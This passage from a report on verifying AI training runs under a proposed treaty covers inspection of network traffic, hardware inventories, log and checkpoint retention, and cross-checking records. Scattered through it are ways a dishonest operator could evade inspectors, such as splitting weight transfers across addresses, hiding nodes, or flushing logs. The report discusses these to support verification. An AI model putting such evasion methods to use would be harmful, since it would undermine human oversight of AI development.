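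An operator could spread the transfer over a month at an average of 0.6 megabits a second, less than a video call uses. Traffic to a single address would still add up to 204 GB, but the operator could split the transfer among hundreds of addresses. The operator could also shrink the weights to four bits each, which would reduce the total to about 51 GB with some loss of quality. At a site that sends answers to millions of users, flow records would be unlikely to reveal such a transfer, and they don't cover drives carried out of the building. A log of outside traffic that shows nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that the weights haven't left the building.

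### Runs spread over several sites

If the six copies of Solar Open had been split between two data centers, three in each, each site would have added up its own gradients and sent the result to the other, moving 204 GB in each direction every 16 seconds. That requires a continuous rate of about 100 gigabits a second each way. Over all of pre-training, the traffic would have totaled more than 70 million GB in each direction, enough to show up even in heavily sampled flow records.

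Sites can avoid most of this traffic by exchanging data less often or compressing it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. By the usual formula, that training run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft would require approval for a run of that size, which is less than 3% of the level at which the draft bans training.

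The system, from Pluralis Research, was designed for connections of hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousandth of the speed inside a data center. It divides the model into seven stages, and each machine holds only one. Over the internet, machines pass intermediate results from stage to stage, compressed about a hundredfold, and machines with the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their weights. The run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, with 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster. That was about a twentieth of Solar Open's final speed, so the method is not yet an easy way to hide a run of Solar Open's size. A few data centers with fast private links could do much better than home computers.

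A freeze at one of these machines would capture only about a seventh of the model and perhaps only part of the run's history, because machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Inspectors could not calculate the run's total FLOP from one site's job records. The best evidence would be at Pluralis, whose central services admitted machines to the run, monitored them and saved checkpoints. A covert run across several data centers would probably need similar services, and the records at any one site may show their address.

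Matching records from the other sites would also help inspectors test the operator's explanation. If site A sent 500 TB to site B and the operator calls it a backup, site B's storage should have grown by about 500 TB. If B's storage hardly changed but its GPU network was busy throughout the transfer, the explanation is probably false. Inspectors may be unable to check this without B's records.

Records at site B may disappear while inspectors are still traveling to site A, and B may be in another country. A freeze could therefore require the operator of site A to list, within a few hours, every outside address that exchanged more than a set amount of data with the site in the past month. A 50 GB threshold would include the transfer of a single copy of Solar Open at four bits per weight, as long as the operator sent the whole copy to one address. The treaty body could then extend the freeze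 to the listed sites with large numbers of AI chips.

### What only the content could settle

Byte counts can't show whether a 204 GB transfer was a model, a video archive or a backup, which model a GPU network was training, or whether the data was what the operator declared. Someone would have to record the content of the traffic to find out from the network, which is difficult even without secrecy concerns. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing everything from a single tap on the links between chips or servers would fill a 1 TB drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so a verifier would have to sample the data or process it immediately.

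The content may also be unreadable. Operators normally encrypt traffic on the outside link, and some also encrypt it between chips, so a recording is useless without the keys. Cankaya adds in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that the GPU network carries arrays of numbers that mean little without the operator's description of the work. The outside link is easier to tap and carries the actual requests and answers.

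Reading the content also raises the same secrecy problem as re-running part of the training, because the GPU network carries the weights. The outside link carries customers' private conversations and business secrets. A state is unlikely to accept a recorder that sends any of this to a rival.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this. A device on the outside link would compute a hash, a short fingerprint, of all data passing in either direction. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Later the verifier could pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would check the data without showing it to the verifier. Either the device would sit just inside the point where the site decrypts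 incoming traffic, or the operator would store the encryption keys.

Nobody has yet tested the complete device, and it could not fingerprint anything sent before it was installed. For an earlier transfer, inspectors would have a better chance looking for the file at the receiving end. If the recipient still has a 204 GB file that arrived at the recorded time, inspectors can load it to see whether it is a model.

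## Hardware inventories

Job lists, power logs and network counters cover only the machines connected to them. If a site lists 63 nodes and has ten more in a locked room, the records for the 63 can be complete and accurate and still omit the ten. Inspectors need an inventory to know which machines the other records should cover, and because some of the evidence is physical and people can carry it out of the building.

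### What the list has to contain

A useful inventory lists every chip separately. If it recorded only "504 B200 GPUs", nobody could tell a week later whether the 504 chips on the floor were the same ones.

| Field | What inspectors use it for |
|---|---|
| Chip model | Looking up the chip's peak speed |
| Serial number or device identifier | Telling it apart from other chips of the same model |
| Node | Matching it to job records and telemetry |
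| Rack position | Finding it on foot |
| Network port | Matching it to byte counters, and working out which chips could have trained one model together |
| Dates of installation and removal | Working out how long it could have been running |

Storage drives need the same treatment, because they hold the checkpoints. The Solar Open cluster had a shared storage system of about 2,252 TB. Systems like this usually spread each file over many drives, with enough extra information to rebuild it if a few drives fail. One missing drive is therefore unlikely to matter, but if an operator removes enough drives at once, the checkpoints are lost. A drive outside the shared system, such as one in a server or a desk drawer, can hold a complete copy of the weights by itself.

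Most modern drives also record how many hours they have been switched on and how much data has been written to them, and wiping a drive normally does not reset these counters. If the inventory says a drive was installed in August but an inspection finds that it has run for only nine hours, someone probably installed it the night before the inspection.

### Three ways to list the same machines

The operator's declared list is usually an asset database, backed by purchase orders, delivery notes and customs papers. Unlike a count of the machines now in the building, it can go back to the first delivery. But people update it by hand, so it may miss a server that a technician moved or half an order that went to another site. Customs papers may give the number and value of the goods without serial numbers. Machine names can also mislead. Lablup mentions nodes numbered as high as gpu124 on a cluster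 of 63. The numbering probably continues from another group of machines, but an inspector would have to ask about the other 61 numbers.

Inspectors can collect another list from the machines themselves. The GPU driver, the software through which a server controls its GPUs, lists each GPU's model and identifier. The server's management controller lists boards, power supplies and often drives, even when the main system is off. Switches keep neighbor tables, which show what is at the other end of each cable. A script can gather all of this from 63 nodes in minutes.

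Broken parts tend to disappear from the machine-reported list. At least twice in 55 days, a GPU on the Solar Open cluster lost its connection to its server, a fault that normally takes a reboot to fix. Until the fault was fixed, the driver would have shown one GPU too few. A switch commonly drops a node from its neighbor table a couple of minutes after the node goes silent. After a repair, a management controller may still show the old board's serial number, or none at all. The operator also controls all of this software, so a dishonest operator can edit the results.

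A physical count is the slowest of these methods, but the only one that can find machines nobody declared or connected. Inspectors can count servers from the aisle, but the GPUs are inside, under heat sinks, and reading a chip's serial number generally means taking its server offline. On a cluster where 60 nodes train together, taking one offline stops the run. Inspectors who multiply 63 servers by eight GPUs each will get 504 even if one socket is empty, and they may miss spare parts in a storeroom or at a repair shop. It makes sense to open the idle nodes first and rely on the driver's list for the rest until the next pause in training.

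Comparing the lists helps because they tend to be wrong for different reasons. A GPU that is in the database and the rack but missing from the driver's list is probably broken. If it is in the rack and the driver's list but not in the database, the operator should explain the omission. If it is only in the database, inspectors should ask for the repair records.

### The most a site could have computed

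Inspectors can use an inventory to calculate the most computation a site could have done, by assuming that every chip ran at its peak rate for as long as it was there. If the chips arrived or left at different times, inspectors calculate this for each chip and add up the results. For 504 B200s over 73 days, the maximum is 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit ones. Solar Open's training used about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 16-bit maximum was nearly five times the amount used. The maximum is still useful for checking estimates from job records, energy or checkpoints. If an estimate exceeds it, either the estimate is wrong or the inventory is missing some chips.

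The same reasoning applies to power. At up to 14.3 kW each, 63 nodes can draw about 900 kW, so if the meter for the server room shows 1.5 MW, inspectors should look for more machines.

Suppose an operator declares 63 nodes but inspectors count 71. Over 73 days, the 64 GPUs in the eight extra nodes could have performed 9.1 × 10²³ operations at their 16-bit peak, just short of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the MIRI draft bans training. If delivery papers show that the extra nodes arrived two weeks ago, the figure falls to 1.7 × 10²³. The installation date therefore matters as much as the count, and an operator could easily falsify it unless the supplier's papers also record it.

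The ceiling can rule out a violation only at very small or very new sites. At peak speed, 504 B200s would need just over ten days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A single eight-GPU node could pass the draft's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in less than a week, so an inventory that is wrong by one node can hide a run that needed approval.

For larger sites, Scher and Thiergart's check for unexplained chip-hours, which they call compute accounting, starts from the ceiling. On the Solar Open cluster, about 71,000 of the 883,000 available GPU-hours were not explained by the 60-node jobs, and more than half of these were on the three nodes outside each job. At Solar Open's training speed, the 71,000 unexplained GPU-hours would have been enough for about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 13 times the approval threshold. An operator would therefore have to account for its spare nodes as carefully as for those in the main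 run.

### Why honest inventories keep changing

Spare nodes are rarely just waiting to be used. Lablup found that three of the 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all the times a node was left out of a training job. Operators had set aside most of the frequently absent nodes by running small jobs on them, because the nodes seemed slow. Node gpu074 was running these small jobs for all the time it spent outside the main run. An inspector with only the list of 60-node jobs might wrongly conclude that gpu074 had been removed from the building.

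Another node, gpu085, missed 393 hours of training and ran small jobs for only 4% of that time. Lablup says the scheduler needed only 60 of the 63 nodes and happened to choose others. But gpu085 had failed twice on October 23 with errors in the links between its GPUs, so it may have spent some of those hours under repair. A repair log would show whether it did.

The operators also replaced a GPU in node gpu124 on November 17, after the server stopped recognizing it. When part of a GPU's memory develops a fault, the chip can switch to a spare row of memory cells. Before that, this GPU had switched rows slowly at first, then more than 200 times in about a week from late October, for a total of 254. The hardware corrected all of these errors, and the driver logged no serious fault.

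If an operator replaces a faulty chip, inspectors who arrive the next day with an inventory from the start of the month will find one serial number missing and one unfamiliar. They would see the same discrepancy if the operator had taken the chip away to use elsewhere. To tell the two cases apart, they need the fault report, both serial numbers, the date of the swap, the supplier's return number and the shipping receipt. Telemetry can support the operator's account, because each chip has its own count of replaced memory rows, and the count should drop when a new chip is installed.

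A working machine can also be missing from a list because of paperwork. After one hardware replacement on the cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licenses, so the nodes could not rejoin the scheduler's pool and restarts failed for hours, even though all the hardware was present.

At a larger site, some repairs are almost certain to happen while inspectors are on their way. Lablup cites Meta's training of Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, mostly because of hardware. A freeze that banned every repair would soon halt such a run. It would be better to allow repairs if the operator photographs the work, records the serial numbers of the old and new parts, and keeps the old part on site. Returns to suppliers should wait, because an operator could remove working GPUs by labelling them faulty.

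### What people have to stop doing

Data centers destroy old data as a matter of good practice, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes how in SP 800-88, a guideline it last revised in September 2025. It distinguishes three levels:

- *Clear* means overwriting the data with ordinary commands, which protects against simple attempts to recover it.
- *Purge* means making recovery infeasible even for a laboratory. One method is to erase the key of a drive that encrypts everything it stores, which takes seconds.
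- *Destroy* means making the drive itself unusable, for example by shredding or burning it.

All of this has to stop when the request arrives. Some cloud providers also automatically wipe local drives when a customer returns a server, and that has to stop too. Failed drives can go into a locked cage instead of a shredder.

NIST also recommends filling in a certificate for each drive that is wiped or destroyed, with its serial number, the method, the date and the name of the person responsible. A hold should cover these certificates, because an honest operator needs them to account for drives that no longer exist. They may also show an unusual rise in destruction, such as 40 drives shredded in the week before the request at a site that normally shreds two a week.

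Racks should stay where they are. Moving one, even for innocent reasons, means the port counters no longer match the machines, and unplugging a server erases the contents of its memory. Firmware resets also have to wait, because restoring a management controller to its factory settings can erase its event log, which may show when someone opened the case or cut the power. If a reset is unavoidable, the operator should save the log first.

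### Lists from outside the site

Inspectors would learn most from an inventory compiled by someone other than the operator. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of existing AI chips. They propose a registry in which data center operators record which chips they own and where they are. Inspectors would then check a random sample on site. They think this system could be ready in less than a year. Sampling works well for finding declared chips that have gone missing, but it cannot find unregistered chips, so inspectors would still have to search the building.

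The closest thing to such a registry in late 2026 is probably the paperwork for US export controls. Exporters generally have to keep their records for five years. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the controls can also apply to a chip after delivery, through use, storage and disposal. A data center's compliance files may therefore help trace a retired GPU.

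The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the transaction meets certain reporting requirements, and those reports could give inspectors an outside record of deliveries.

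The rule also restricts chips for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A B200 scores about 36,000, so about 333 of them reach the limit, fewer than the Solar Open cluster had. The limit also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. An operator near the limit would therefore need to know how many chips served each customer and when, which is nearly the same information inspectors want.

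Export records have large gaps, however. They don't cover chips that never cross a border, so for a site inside the United States inspectors would need import papers or suppliers' sales records. Wasil and colleagues point out that a country can avoid customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones. Smuggled chips are missing too. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Legal sales can also be hard to follow, since a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

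The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on where exported chips are. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By July it was on its way into the Senate's annual defense bill (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026), and negotiations were still going on in mid-November. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips, with "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one option. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the operator can move the evidence first.

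Chips could also answer signals from trusted servers, which would estimate each chip's distance from how long its reply takes. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA told him privately that it could meet them. The Georgetown researchers compared five kinds of location check, and only physical inspections and these timed signals met all their criteria. Inventory software was not secure enough. In their simulations, the signals always found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

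Timed signals would still help only to a limited extent in a freeze. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a reply after four milliseconds places a chip within roughly 400 km of the server. That can show that a chip has probably not reached another continent, but not that it is still in the same building. Scher and Thiergart add that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could answer in its place from elsewhere. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends combining the signals with a central registry, which could supply the chip's address.

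## How quickly the records are erased

Most of these records disappear without anyone trying to hide anything. Disk space is limited, so nearly every program that writes logs, readings or checkpoints also has a rule for deleting old ones. A freeze has to suspend these rules before the records are deleted, and the time available depends largely on a few default settings.

### Four kinds of routine loss

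| What triggers the loss | Typical record | Does it continue after the run ends? |
|---|---|---|
| Age: the record is older than a set limit | Power and GPU readings | Yes, until nothing is left |
| Size: the log reaches a set size | Text printed by a training program | No, unless something else writes to the same log |
| Number of copies: a new copy pushes out the oldest | Checkpoints | No, unless another run saves to the same place |
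| The end of the job or machine | Files on a temporary disk | The loss happens at that moment |

If a run finished three weeks ago, its last few checkpoints may well still exist because no newer ones have replaced them, but GPU readings with a 15-day limit will all be gone. If the run is still going, the checkpoints are at greater risk than the readings, since the job may replace every checkpoint within a day, while only the oldest day of readings is deleted in that time.

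The periods below are defaults or examples from software manuals, and sites often change them, so inspectors need the site's own settings. A hold should cover the settings files and their change history, because an operator that cut its retention period from 15 days to one just before the request would have erased two weeks of readings through what looks like routine maintenance.

### Deletion by age

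The shortest limit applies to Kubernetes events, the notices that help show when a job started and on which nodes. Platform9's *Kubernetes Event Disappears After 60mins* gives the default lifetime as one hour, which limits the load on the cluster's central database. Administrators can change the default, and the developers of StarlingX, an open-source cloud platform, lengthened it after a bug report, *kubernetes api-server event time to live needs to be increased*, described an hour as too short to work out what had gone wrong.

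OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes, deletes events after three hours by default. According to Red Hat's *Events older than 3 hr are not getting purged automatically in RHOCP4*, some events remained after that, and the company closed the report without a fix. Events are therefore worth looking for even after the limit has passed. A missing event is only weak evidence that nothing happened, because Kubernetes' *Events* describes events as "best-effort, supplemental data".

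Telemetry usually lasts longer. Prometheus' *Storage* gives a default retention of 15 days, which applies if the administrator has set no limit on either age or size. Prometheus stores readings in blocks, which can each cover up to 36 hours under 15-day retention, and it deletes a block only when everything in it has expired. The oldest readings may therefore survive a day or so past the limit before the whole block is deleted at once.

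Deleting particular readings by hand through Prometheus's own interface leaves more of a trace. Prometheus first records the deletion in a separate file and removes the data later. A copy of the whole data directory made soon after the deletion request might therefore contain both the readings and evidence that someone tried to delete them.

How long cloud flow logs are kept depends on where the customer sends them. Google Cloud sends them by default to a log store that keeps entries for 30 days. AWS customers can send them to the CloudWatch service, which keeps them indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, or to ordinary cloud storage.

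Slurm keeps job records forever unless the administrator sets a retention limit. With a limit set, it deletes expired records without archiving them unless the administrator also turns on archiving, which is off by default, according to SchedMD. Even then, the archive files go by default to /tmp, a directory that many Linux systems clear when they restart. Slurm's usage totals for each account have their own retention limit, so they may still show how much computing an account used after its job records are deleted.

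The unit of the limit matters too. If an administrator sets the limit to two months, Slurm purges old records only at the start of each month. On November 30 the database still holds records of every job that ended in September, but the purge on December 1 deletes them all. Inspectors whose request arrives one day late can therefore lose a month of job records. With a limit of 60 days, the same delay would lose them one day of records.

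Slurm 26.05, this year's release, adds a separate time limit for job scripts, so a site may now have a complete list of jobs but none of the scripts that show what the jobs did. In *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*, Nielsen advises administrators to start with a limit of 2,000 days, about five and a half years, and lower it gradually. At sites that follow this advice, recent scripts should be safe for some time.

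### Deletion by size

Kubernetes starts a new container log file when the current one reaches 10 MiB (about 10 million bytes) and keeps five files per container. If a container writes 1 MiB a minute, those files hold about the last 50 minutes of its output.

The log of a program that prints less lasts far longer. If a run like Solar Open printed one 200-byte line per 16-second iteration, it would produce about 1 MB a day, and 50 MiB would hold seven weeks of output. But an operator could erase that history in minutes, without deleting any files, by turning on detailed debugging messages. A hold should forbid any increase in logging that pushes out older entries.

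Inspectors can also miss log files that still exist. The usual command for reading container logs, kubectl logs, returns only the newest file, but up to four older ones may remain on the node's disk. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-2411* (2018), the design document for this system, the software compresses all of these older files except the most recent. Someone has to copy the older files directly from each node.

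The event logs in server management controllers are also small, commonly holding a few hundred to a few thousand entries. When one fills up, some controllers overwrite the oldest entries and others stop recording. A faulty fan that triggers an error every few seconds could fill such a log within hours. The Kubernetes audit log, which an administrator has to switch on, has more room because Kubernetes by default doesn't limit the number of old log files it keeps.

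Prometheus can also have a size limit, and if a site limits both age and size, whichever limit is reached first applies. During a freeze, an operator with a size limit could erase old telemetry by following an order to record more. Suppose the limit leaves room for 15 days of readings taken every 30 seconds, and the order requires one reading a second. If the operator speeds up every measurement, the new data fills the same space in half a day and replaces everything recorded before the request. The operator should lift the size limit first, or send the faster readings to a separate database.

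### Deletion by number of copies

Training programs differ widely in how many checkpoints they keep. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual for one of its training tools, says the tool keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit, and gives two as an example limit. AMD's *Checkpoint management* covers Primus, a tool that configures several training programs. When the user turns on checkpointing for one of these programs, TorchTitan, Primus saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and keeps the latest ten.

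If a job continues to run after the request, the checkpoints that existed at that moment will all be gone after at most

turnover time = number of copies kept × interval between saves

A system that keeps only the latest ten copies and saves a new one every 133.5 minutes, Solar Open's interval, replaces all ten in about 22 hours. One that keeps only two and saves every 48 minutes, Ling-1T's interval, replaces both in about an hour and a half.

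Solar Open's developers also used TorchTitan and seem to have saved a checkpoint every 500 steps. Ten checkpoints would have taken up only about 13 TB, but Lablup recorded storage growth of about 510 TB, so the developers evidently kept far more than ten. An inspector who assumed they had kept the default ten would have badly underestimated how much was stored.

NVIDIA's tool exempts two checkpoints from the limit: the latest one and the one with the best test score, however old it is. It also exempts any checkpoint that has a symbolic link, a kind of shortcut, pointing to it from the main checkpoint directory. An operator that uses this tool could therefore comply with a hold by creating a link to every existing checkpoint, which takes one short script and does not interrupt training.

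Unfinished checkpoints are easier to lose. The tool marks a checkpoint as in progress until the save is complete. If the job dies first, the mark stays, and the restarted job replaces the marked copy when it reaches the same step again. If the number of copies is limited, the restarted job may delete the marked copy sooner. In one optional mode, a checkpoint can stay marked even after all its data has reached the disk. If a crash interrupts a save around the time of the request, the operator should copy the marked directory before restarting the job.

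The last checkpoint of a run may also contain less than the earlier ones. With AMD's TorchTitan settings, the final save holds the model but not the optimizer state, which inspectors need to repeat the training. The nine checkpoints before it can still be complete, but someone who tidies up after a successful run is likely to delete them and keep only the final one.

Copies outside the cluster often last longer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps and using a scheduled job to copy the completed ones to Amazon's S3 cloud storage. The example in Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* keeps two checkpoints on the local disk, but every copy uploaded to S3 stays there until the customer deletes it or sets a rule that deletes old files automatically. A hold should also suspend those rules and name the customer,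 who controls them.

### Loss with the job or machine

Kubernetes deletes a pod's logs when it evicts the pod. When a container restarts, Kubernetes by default keeps the log of only one earlier attempt. If the 30 failures after Solar Open's 25.4-hour job had been container restarts under these defaults, the second would have deleted the training log and kept the log of a failure.

Checkpoints can disappear in the same way. Removing a container normally deletes anything a program wrote inside it rather than to an outside directory. Red Hat's system saves checkpoints to a temporary volume on each node, then uploads them to S3. Kubernetes deletes that volume when the pod ends, so the newest checkpoint may be lost if a job stops before the upload finishes.

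Simply switching off deletion can cause more checkpoints to be lost. Red Hat warns that saving a checkpoint can temporarily take twice its final size or more, and that this is the most common reason pods run out of disk space and Kubernetes evicts them. If an operator obeys a hold by keeping every checkpoint on a small temporary volume, the volume fills up, Kubernetes evicts the pod, and all the checkpoints on the volume are lost. On such a system, the operator should move old checkpoints to permanent storage.

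Rented machines can disappear entirely. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes the training of a small Tamil language model on one rented machine with eight GPUs. A second computer copied the newest checkpoint off the machine about every two hours. When training ended, the rented machine waited for confirmation that the final checkpoint and the run records were safe, then shut itself down permanently. This was sensible because rented GPUs cost money even when idle. The final checkpoint reached the second computer at 07:48, and by 07:51 the machine was gone from the provider's list. A freeze that began at 07:52 would have been too late to capture anything from the machine, and inspectors would have needed the second computer and the provider's rental records.

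The training data may not outlast the run either. Many systems prepare each batch of data just before the GPUs need it and discard it right after use. *BatchWeave* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that stores the prepared batches so that a run can return to an earlier checkpoint and reuse exactly the same data. It deletes a batch once no current checkpoint needs it. In a test run of 1,010 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps, this kept storage below 9.8 GiB, compared with 34.9 GiB without deletion.

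Inspectors need the data batches used between two checkpoints to repeat that segment of training. The system can delete those batches as soon as it has saved the second checkpoint, because a run that restarts from there no longer needs them. A hold therefore has to name the batches as well as the checkpoints.

The operator may be able to prepare the batches again from the original data, but Sun and colleagues note that the result can differ if any part of the preparation is random. Keeping every prepared batch can also be expensive, because preparation greatly expands some kinds of data. In one of their robotics examples, which used camera video, preparation made the data 288 to 5,263 times larger.

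### How much of a run survives

For records with an age limit, a simple formula gives the share of a finished run that a freeze can still save:

surviving share = min(L, max(0, R − d)) ÷ L

L is the length of the run in days, R is the retention period, and d is the number of days between the end of the run and the start of the freeze. The "max" stops the result from going below zero, and the "min" stops it from exceeding the whole run. For a 60-day run with 15-day retention and a freeze five days after the end, ten days of readings survive, or one sixth of the run.

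| Retention period | Freeze on the last day | 5 days later | 15 days later | 30 days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 25% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 days | 50% | 42% | 25% | 0% |
| 90 days | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

(All figures are for a 60-day run.)

With the default 15-day retention period, most of the readings from a 60-day run are erased before it ends. Even an immediate freeze at the end of the run saves only a quarter of them, so freezing quickly can't make up for a short retention period. To keep the whole run, the retention period has to be at least L + d, where L is the length of the run and d is the delay between its end and the freeze. To keep a 60-day run fully visible for a month afterward, a treaty would have to require 90 days of retention at all times, before anyone requested a freeze.

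If readings had been deleted after 15 days, only about a fifth of the 73 days in the scheduler's log would still have had readings on the day Solar Open's training ended.

The records that survive are always from the end of the run. Records from the last ten days can show how many chips were working and how fast, but not how the run began, so an operator could present those days as a short, legal continuation of an older model. Job records usually last much longer. If they show that the same 60 nodes worked on the job for 60 days, inspectors can combine that length with the speed measured in the last ten days to estimate the run's total computation. The estimate may be somewhat too high, since training software tends to get faster during a run.

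The formula doesn't apply when files are deleted to stay within a limit on size or number, because that deletion stops when the job does. If Solar Open had kept only its last ten checkpoints, they would have covered about the last 20 hours of training, or just over 1% of the 73 days. They would still have been there a month later unless someone had removed them or reused the directory.

### The losses on one timeline

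The table below shows when the last record from before an inspection request disappears, and the deadlines inspectors would face. It assumes that the job is still running and no freeze is in force.

| Time after the request | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50 minutes | Container logs are gone, if the program prints 1 MiB a minute |
| 1 hour | Kubernetes events are gone (3 hours on OpenShift) |
| 1 hour 36 minutes | Both checkpoints are gone, if the job keeps two and saves every 48 minutes |
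| 12 hours | *Chemical weapons inspectors could reach the country's point of entry* |
| 22 hours | All ten checkpoints are gone, if the job keeps ten and saves every 133.5 minutes |
| 24 hours | *The host must have granted access under the MIRI draft, if the council acted at once* |
| 5 days | *The suspected country's explanation is due under the MIRI draft*; a third of the telemetry is gone with Prometheus' default |
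| 15 days | All telemetry is gone with Prometheus' default |
| 30 days | Flow logs are gone with Google Cloud's default |
| 2 to 3 months | Job records are gone, if the site has a two-month limit |
| No limit | Slurm job records, NeMo AutoModel checkpoints and copies in cloud storage remain, if nobody has changed the defaults |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council's decision time is added to the 24-hour notice period. Even if the Council agreed immediately, inspectors could arrive two hours after the last of ten checkpoints had been erased. Shortening the notice period to 12 hours would save some of those checkpoints, but not the events or the busiest logs, which can only be protected by a duty to preserve records that takes effect within minutes.

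An operator can meet such a duty only if it has prepared. Someone on the night shift would need to know which settings to change and have permission to change them. A treaty could require each large data center to have a tested script that suspends all automatic deletion. An undeclared site will have no such script, so inspectors there should expect to lose the records with the shortest retention limits.

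Telemetry is less urgent to capture in the first hour, but diplomatic delays affect it more. If the two governments spend five days exchanging explanations before the freeze begins, a site using Prometheus' default 15-day retention loses a third of the telemetry it had. If a run is still going, new readings replace the lost ones, but the record of its earlier weeks keeps shrinking.

### Existing duties to keep records

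The European Union's AI Act has rules on keeping records, but they barely cover the machines that train models. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) describes the two main rules. Under Article 19, providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs those systems generate automatically, as far as they control them, for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 18 requires them to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Neither article requires them to keep the model's weights available.

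The six-month rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rule by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It will now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association.

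Once Article 19 applies, it will cover the logs of a finished system in use, such as a program that screens job applicants. It does not mention the job records, power readings or network counters of the cluster that trained the model.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models come closer, because they require developers to document, among other things, how much computing they used for training and how long it took. These rules already apply, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the amendment did not delay them. Inspectors could compare the documented figures with their own estimates, but the developer writes the document and does not have to keep the logs that support it. The Act also exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and a government would probably use such a system for a secret training run.

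The closest existing model for a freeze is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime. Each member country must be able to order a person or company to preserve specific computer data quickly, for up to 90 days at a time, while the authorities seek permission to see it. One member can also ask another to preserve data on the other's territory before formally requesting the data, and each has a contact point on duty around the clock for such requests. This would suit cases where the cloud customer or a second data center is abroad. However, the convention covers criminal investigations rather than arms control, and China, unlike the United States, has not joined it.

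## Checking, copying and sealing the records

Even after a fast and complete hold, most of the records inspectors have come from the party they suspect, whose staff can edit them. Because that party may have invented the evidence, it is reasonable to question whether preserving it is worth the effort.

The main reply is that a large training run leaves traces in many systems, and a false account would have to match all of them.

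### One event in several records

On the Solar Open cluster, every checkpoint changed several readings at about the same time. GPU use dipped, data bound for storage built up in the nodes' memory, the write rate jumped, and requests backed up in a queue. Lablup found that an average write request took 2.03 seconds during a save, including 1.89 seconds of waiting. If an operator's file list includes a checkpoint from 3 a.m. but none of these readings changed then, there is a problem with the list, the clock or the readings.

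Inspectors can compare many other pairs of records in the same way:

| One record | The other record | What inspectors would expect on the Solar Open cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Job hours | Electricity meter | At most about 1,450 MWh for 60 nodes over 1,690 hours, plus cooling |
| Inventory | Nodes named in the job list | Every node in a job is among the 63 in the inventory, and the operator can explain any node that rarely appears |
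| Checkpoint times | Storage traffic | A burst of about 1.3 TB of writing for each checkpoint |
| Number of checkpoints saved | Growth in storage | About 680 TB for 523 checkpoints. Storage grew by only 510 TB, so there should be a record of deleting about 170 TB |

If all these records agree, inspectors can be fairly confident that those machines did a job of about that size at about that time. They still don't know whether it was training or, say, a large simulation. They also can't be sure that the operator declared everything, because undeclared machines with their own power and network may not contradict any of the other machines' records. Harack and colleagues point out that proving something exists is generally much easier than proving it doesn't. Counting the unexplained chip-hours at least puts an upper limit on the undeclared work the known chips could have done.

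Agreement is worth more when the records are independent. Harack and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance that a violation escapes two separate checks:

chance of escaping both = chance of escaping the first × chance of escaping the second

If a violation has a 20% chance of escaping one check and a 5% chance of escaping another, it has a 1% chance of escaping both, provided the two checks fail for unrelated reasons. On the Solar Open cluster, the readings for a checkpoint all came from software on the nodes and went into one database. Anyone with full control of that database could have changed all of them, so for this purpose they are closer to one record than to four. Lablup also found that the amount of data each node wrote matched the amount that reached storage, at 20.55 GB, but it measured both from the nodes' side.

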